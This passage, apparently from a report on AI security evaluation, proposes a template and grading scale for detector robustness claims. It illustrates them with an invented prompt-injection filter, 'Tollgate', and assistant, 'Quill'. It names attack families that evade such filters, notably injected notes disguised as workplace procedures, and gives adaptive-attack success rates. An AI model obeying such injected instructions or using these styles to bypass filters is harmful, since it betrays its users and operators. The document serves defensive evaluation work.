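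A fixed benchmark would still be a good guide if adaptive attacks ranked systems in the same order. The evidence is mixed. Timm and colleagues compared their random candidates with an expert's for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in five domains each. The two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert's candidates tended to succeed where the random ones did. But both sets used the same 67 techniques, and neither involved a search against the target.

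Nasr and colleagues, who did search against the target, found less reassuring results. Among eight defences tested on simulated agent tasks, MetaSecAlign had the third-lowest attack success rate against a fixed template (5%) and the second-highest against adaptive search (96%). Many of the adaptive rates are too close together to rank reliably, but an operator who chose MetaSecAlign for its 5% would have gained very little protection against an attacker who adapts.

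Testers can get some of both advantages by keeping the attacker fixed instead of the attacks. They give the same search program the same goals, access and number of queries against every system, and let it find a different attack for each. The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* does roughly this, with three language models as attackers. The results can be compared across systems, and each is a lower bound on what an attacker with that access and number of queries could achieve.

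A fixed attack program may work better against some defences than others, as AutoAttack did. A detector could therefore rank first because the program happens to work poorly against it. A buyer can use a fixed attacker to eliminate weak detectors, but should have experts design attacks against the ones that remain.

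## A proposed report, filled in for an example detector

A buyer comparing two detectors usually has to rely on reports that omit different details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 against a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Each included useful details that the other two lacked. A fixed list of fields would help because readers could see which ones a seller had left blank.

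The list below is a proposal based on the rules and evidence in the previous sections. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it helps buyers choose better detectors.

| Field | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| 1. Version and test date | Sellers retrain and update detectors, and a result covers only one version. |
| 2. Threshold, and false positive rate on named harmless traffic | A seller can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, and the cost in false alarms depends on what customers send. |
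| 3. Attacker's goal, judge, and the judge's error rates | A success rate means little if readers don't know what counted as a success or how often the judge was wrong. |
| 4. Attacker's knowledge and access | Someone who has the weights or sees scores can usually find an evasion with far fewer live queries than someone who sees only verdicts. |
| 5. Budget and testers' skill | Ten failed tries by a novice and 100 failed hours by an expert support very different claims. |
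| 6. Static and adaptive rates, side by side | The gap between them shows how far the detection rate depends on attackers who don't adapt. |
| 7. Success curve with confidence intervals | Operators face attackers with different budgets, and small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. |
| 8. Worst attack family | Attackers will use whatever works best, and an average hides it. |
| 9. Failed attacks and sanity checks | A failed attack is evidence only if it could have beaten a weak detector. |
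| 10. Other safeguards switched on | Account bans or a cautious model may stop attacks that the detector missed. |
| 11. Events that trigger a retest | Readers need to know when to stop relying on the result. |

Several of these fields have precedents. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies security products. Its *Criteria for evaluation in view of a first level security certification* (2020) require the seller to name the exact version, the threats it counters and the conditions it needs. Those conditions must be realistic, so the seller of a consumer desktop product may not assume that guards watch the room around the clock. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* calls for developers to report false positive rates on harmless prompts and explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings. It also calls for separate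 results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

Field 4 still lacks a common vocabulary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. They propose a taxonomy of access methods for tests of dangerous capabilities, and tests of detectors could use a similar one.

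### An invented prompt-injection filter

Tollgate is an invented filter that scans emails and documents before Quill, an invented AI office assistant, reads them. The seller advertises "99.2% detection". Three outside testers tried to make Quill carry out 100 unauthorised actions in a simulated office, such as sending a contract to an outside address. Every number about Tollgate in this section is also invented.

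| Field | Tollgate's entry (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| 1. Version and date | Tollgate 3.2, protecting Quill 2; 2 to 20 November 2026 |
| 2. Threshold and false positives | Threshold 0.80, as shipped. Flags 60 of 20,000 ordinary office emails and documents (0.30%, interval 0.23% to 0.39%) and 40 of 2,000 genuine security notices and password resets (2.0%, interval 1.5% to 2.7%) |
| 3. Goal and judge | Quill completes the unauthorised action. A script checks the simulated office for it; the script missed 2 of 100 planted successes and wrongly accepted none of 200 failures |
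| 4. Knowledge and access | Testers knew the design and the training data, but had no weights and saw only verdicts |
| 5. Budget and skill | Up to 1,000 queries per goal, 55,000 in total, for $2,200; 120 hours of work by three people with at least two years' experience of attacking such filters |
| 6. Static and adaptive rates | Known attacks, ten per goal: Tollgate flagged 992 of 1,000; at least one text got past it for 6 goals, and 3 goals succeeded. Adaptive attacks: a text got past it for 71 goals, and 58 succeeded |
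| 7. Success curve | See the next table |
| 8. Worst family | Notes written as workplace procedures, which alone achieved 47 of the 100 goals; the next family achieved 26 |
| 9. Failed attacks and checks | Encoded text achieved no goals. White-on-white text also failed, but only because the mail program removed it. With Tollgate off, known attacks achieved 34 goals and adaptive attacks 83. Quill could do 97 of the 100 tasks when its user asked. Testers found a planted flaw within 40 queries |
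| 10. Other safeguards | Quill's own training on; rate limits and account bans off. A ban after 100 flags would have cost the testers 440 accounts |
| 11. Retest | After any change to Tollgate, its threshold or Quill; after anyone publishes a working attack; otherwise by 31 May 2027 |

| Queries per goal | Goals achieved, of 100 (invented) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% to 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% to 16% |
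| 100 | 31 | 23% to 41% |
| 1,000 | 58 | 48% to 67% |

The advertised 99.2% is accurate, since Tollgate flagged 992 of the 1,000 known attacks. But only 50 of those attacks were written as workplace procedures, and Tollgate missed six of them, or 12%, compared with two of the other 950. A buyer who saw the results for each family of attacks could have guessed that an attacker would start with workplace procedures.

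Tollgate has some value against adaptive attacks, reducing the number of goals they achieved from 83 to 58, or by about 30%. Part of the gap between known and adaptive attacks comes from the number of tries. With ten tries per goal, known attacks achieved three goals and adaptive attacks nine, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the adaptive attacks' successes came later in the search.

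An operator can combine the curve with its own ban rule. About 80% of the testers' queries were flagged, so a rule that bans accounts at 100 flags would allow roughly 125 queries per account. An attacker who uses one account for each goal would achieve about a third of those goals. If that is too many, the operator can ban accounts sooner or stop Quill from sending files outside the company without approval.

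### A claim that someone could prove false

The seller could replace the advertisement with a claim like this one, in which all the numbers are again invented:

Tollgate 3.2 protects Quill 2 at a threshold of 0.80 and wrongly flags at most 0.5% of ordinary office mail. With account bans off, skilled attackers who know Tollgate's design but see only its verdicts achieve at most 45% of goals like those in the test within 100 queries per goal, and at most 70% within 1,000. The claim expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if Tollgate, its threshold or Quill changes, or if someone publishes a working attack.

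Another team could refute this claim by achieving 60 of 100 new goals of the same kinds within 100 queries each, because the 95% interval for that result starts at 50%, above the promised 45%. No such experiment could refute "99.2% detection", because the advertisement doesn't specify an attacker, a threshold or a set of attacks.

Few sellers will voluntarily admit a success rate of up to 70%, so buyers or regulators would probably have to demand the disclosure. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has already acted against one unsupported detection claim. It accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate when independent testing on general-purpose content had found 53%. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado had made the claim for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, but the complaint alleged that the company had built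 the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

Workado settled. The FTC's final order bars it from making misleading claims about how well such a product works, and from making any such claim unless it already has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. The case concerned unfamiliar text, not attackers who adapt, so it doesn't determine whether Tollgate's advertisement would be lawful. Tollgate's seller has good evidence for 99.2% on known attacks, but it's unclear whether customers would take the figure to cover attackers in general. A seller can avoid that risk by naming the test beside the number.

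### Four grades of claim

A full report is too long for a product page or a purchasing rule, so sellers and regulators also need a short form. It could be based on Common Criteria (2022), the product-security standard described earlier. Its evaluators work at five levels. At the lowest, they search public sources for known weaknesses, and at the highest, they analyse the product methodically and attack it as a very capable adversary would. For each level, the standard names the attacker the product resists and the stronger attacker who might still succeed. A similar scale for detectors could have four grades.

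| Grade | Claim | What a buyer or regulator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested on known attacks only | The detector catches attacks like these at the stated false positive rate. Nothing follows about attackers who adapt. |
| 2 | A standard search program failed within budget B | Attackers who rely on similar programs will probably need more than B. A skilled person may need less. |
| 3 | Experts who knew the design but saw only verdicts failed within budget B | Outsiders of similar skill will probably need more than B, as long as the weights and scores stay secret. |
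| 4 | Independent testers with full knowledge failed within budget B | Attackers of similar skill will probably need more than B, even if the design and weights leak. |

"Failed" needs a numerical limit, such as requiring the upper end of the interval for goals achieved to be below 10%. Under that rule, Tollgate could get grade 3 only for a budget of one query per goal. That grade would be accurate but almost useless, so a seller should never print a grade without its budget. Grades 2 to 4 also depend on the sanity checks in field 9, because weak testers fail against weak detectors too.

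No grade justifies calling a detector secure, because the grades cover only one version and the kinds of attack that the testers could think of. A regulator could still use them to set minimum requirements. Grade 1 may be enough for a filter that only sorts suspicious mail for a person to read, while a filter that guards an agent with access to bank accounts should have grade 4 and a large budget. GovAI sketches similar "safeguard levels" for whole deployments, based on which kinds of attacker the combined safeguards can withstand.

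Grade 4 will be rare for now. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of AI models often get limited access, information and time. Testers who never receive the weights can support grade 3 at most, however skilled they are.

### Who can afford the test

Small developers may object that they can't pay for tailored attacks. Larger organisations find them expensive too. Timm and colleagues left such attacks out of their leaderboard because of the cost, and Nasr and colleagues call large-scale human testing expensive. Formal certification can cost even more. Bouffard (2019), in *Certification and IoT*, gave the cost of a Common Criteria evaluation as €60,000 to €200,000.

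France limits the cost by capping the work. ANSSI's *First Level Security Certification for Information Technology Products* (2014) normally allows an independent laboratory 25 person-days within eight weeks, plus ten person-days if the product relies on cryptography. Intrusion detectors and anti-virus programs are eligible. A European standard takes the same approach. Its summary in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) lists defined skill levels and estimated work for each task. Tollgate's 120 hours come to 15 eight-hour days, well under the French cap. The work, at an assumed $150 an hour, and the queries would together cost $20,200.

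The French time cap has a serious drawback for detectors. If a product relies on a library of attack signatures or on an analysis engine, ANSSI's evaluators don't have time to assess how complete or accurate these are. A certificate for an anti-virus program therefore doesn't show how well the program recognises malware. In a fixed-time scheme for AI detectors, evaluators would have to spend most of their days testing how well the detector recognises what it is meant to catch.

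A seller who retrains a filter every week can't hire experts for each version, but could rerun the automated part of the search on 20 of the 100 goals. For Tollgate that would cost about $440 per version, or $23,000 a year. Twenty goals are enough to reveal a large drop in security but not a small one, so the seller would still need to bring the experts back after major changes.

Nasr and colleagues suggest two cheaper steps for academic researchers that would also suit small companies. Developers should spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they often know its weaknesses best, and they should make it easy for others to attack. A developer who can't afford more can still publish an honest grade 1 claim. High testing costs are a good reason to accept a lower grade from a small company, but the company still shouldn't advertise a higher grade than its testing supports.

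### What to publish, delay or share privately

Some developers worry that detailed reports help attackers. The most developed version of this argument comes from an industry body of leading AI companies and concerns tests of biological knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that such reports may increase the risks they describe by showing people how to misuse a model. It sorts information into three tiers:

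- The public may learn the general method, the testers' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks of governments, researchers and other developers also get detailed methods and full threat models.
- Only those responsible for fixing a weakness, and sometimes government agencies, learn exactly how to exploit it. Wider sharing can follow once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

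Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that others could misuse their attack program but consider silence more dangerous, because people would go on deploying defences that only appear robust.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a report can include an attack's success rate without including the attack itself. Most of the eleven fields would fit the Forum's public tier, which may even include the hours testers spent getting the most out of a model. The main exception is the full threat model, which in biology can describe a route to a weapon. But a report on a detector only has to include the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, and what the attacker can see.

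Timm and colleagues published their success rates and costs but kept operational details of the jailbreaks for the unredacted report. The AI Security Institute also sees value in a public version of a developer's safeguard assessment, with redactions if necessary. A detector report could divide public and restricted information like this.

| Who gets it, and when | What they get |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with the report | All eleven fields, with counts, and attack families in general terms |
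| Everyone, after a fix or a date set in advance | Examples from the worst family, and a description of how the testers found them |
| The seller first, then vetted researchers and public bodies | Working attack texts, query logs and the search program's settings |

Setting the publication date in advance matters more for detectors than for ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a bug completely, but a seller who blocks one attack text has not blocked the other texts in its family. If publication had to wait for a complete fix, it might never happen.

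Attackers can use even a bare success rate to choose which filter to try first. Publishing the rate does little harm when anyone can subscribe to the filter and test it. The harm is greater when a weakness is severe and only insiders know of it, and the testers then have good reason to warn customers privately and withhold the rate until the same deadline.

Reporting a good result also requires more openness than reporting a bad one. The Frontier Model Forum mentions experts who want greater transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. The same reasoning applies to a seller who claims that every attack failed.

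### Gaming the template

Sellers will be tempted to fill in any template as favourably as they can. Tollgate's seller could choose easy goals, hire weak testers, measure false positives on unusually bland mail, or commission five tests and publish the best. Carlini and colleagues published their 2019 checklist despite its limits, because each item would have exposed a flaw in evaluations they knew to be broken. The proposed template is likewise meant only to make particular mistakes and tricks harder to hide.

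Some fields in the report make others harder to abuse. If a seller uses weak testers, they are likely to miss a planted flaw, and their attacks will achieve few goals even with the detector switched off. If the seller tests on bland mail, readers can see that as long as the seller has to name the traffic. Choosing easy goals is harder to catch, but an outside body can help. ANSSI refuses clearly misleading applications, such as one for a firewall that asks evaluators to examine only the administrator's login. A similar reviewer could reject a prompt-injection report whose goals leave out data theft.

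The template can't prevent selective publication. Under the French scheme, the company that pays for the evaluation decides whether to publish the certification report, so buyers may never hear of a poor result. Sellers could publicly register each test before it starts and commit to publishing the outcome. Buyers could then see whether a seller had registered five tests but published only one result. Someone would have to run the register, and sellers could still run unregistered tests in private first.

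### Comparing tailored attacks

The last objection is that results from tailored attacks can't be compared, and Nasr and colleagues warn of this for their own success rates. Carlini and colleagues think it is useless to report that defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another, especially if one of the attacks is weak. They would instead compare each defence's score against the strongest attack on it, and only if both defences face the same threat model.

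The objection is right about rankings, which need the same attackers, goals and budget for every product, or at least the same search program.

But many buyers only need to know whether a detector is good enough for a particular use, and a tailored attack can show that it isn't. Suppose an operator can tolerate attackers achieving up to 10% of their goals within 100 queries. Tollgate's testers achieved 31%, and even the lower end of the interval is 23%. The operator can reject Tollgate for this use without knowing how any other product would have done.
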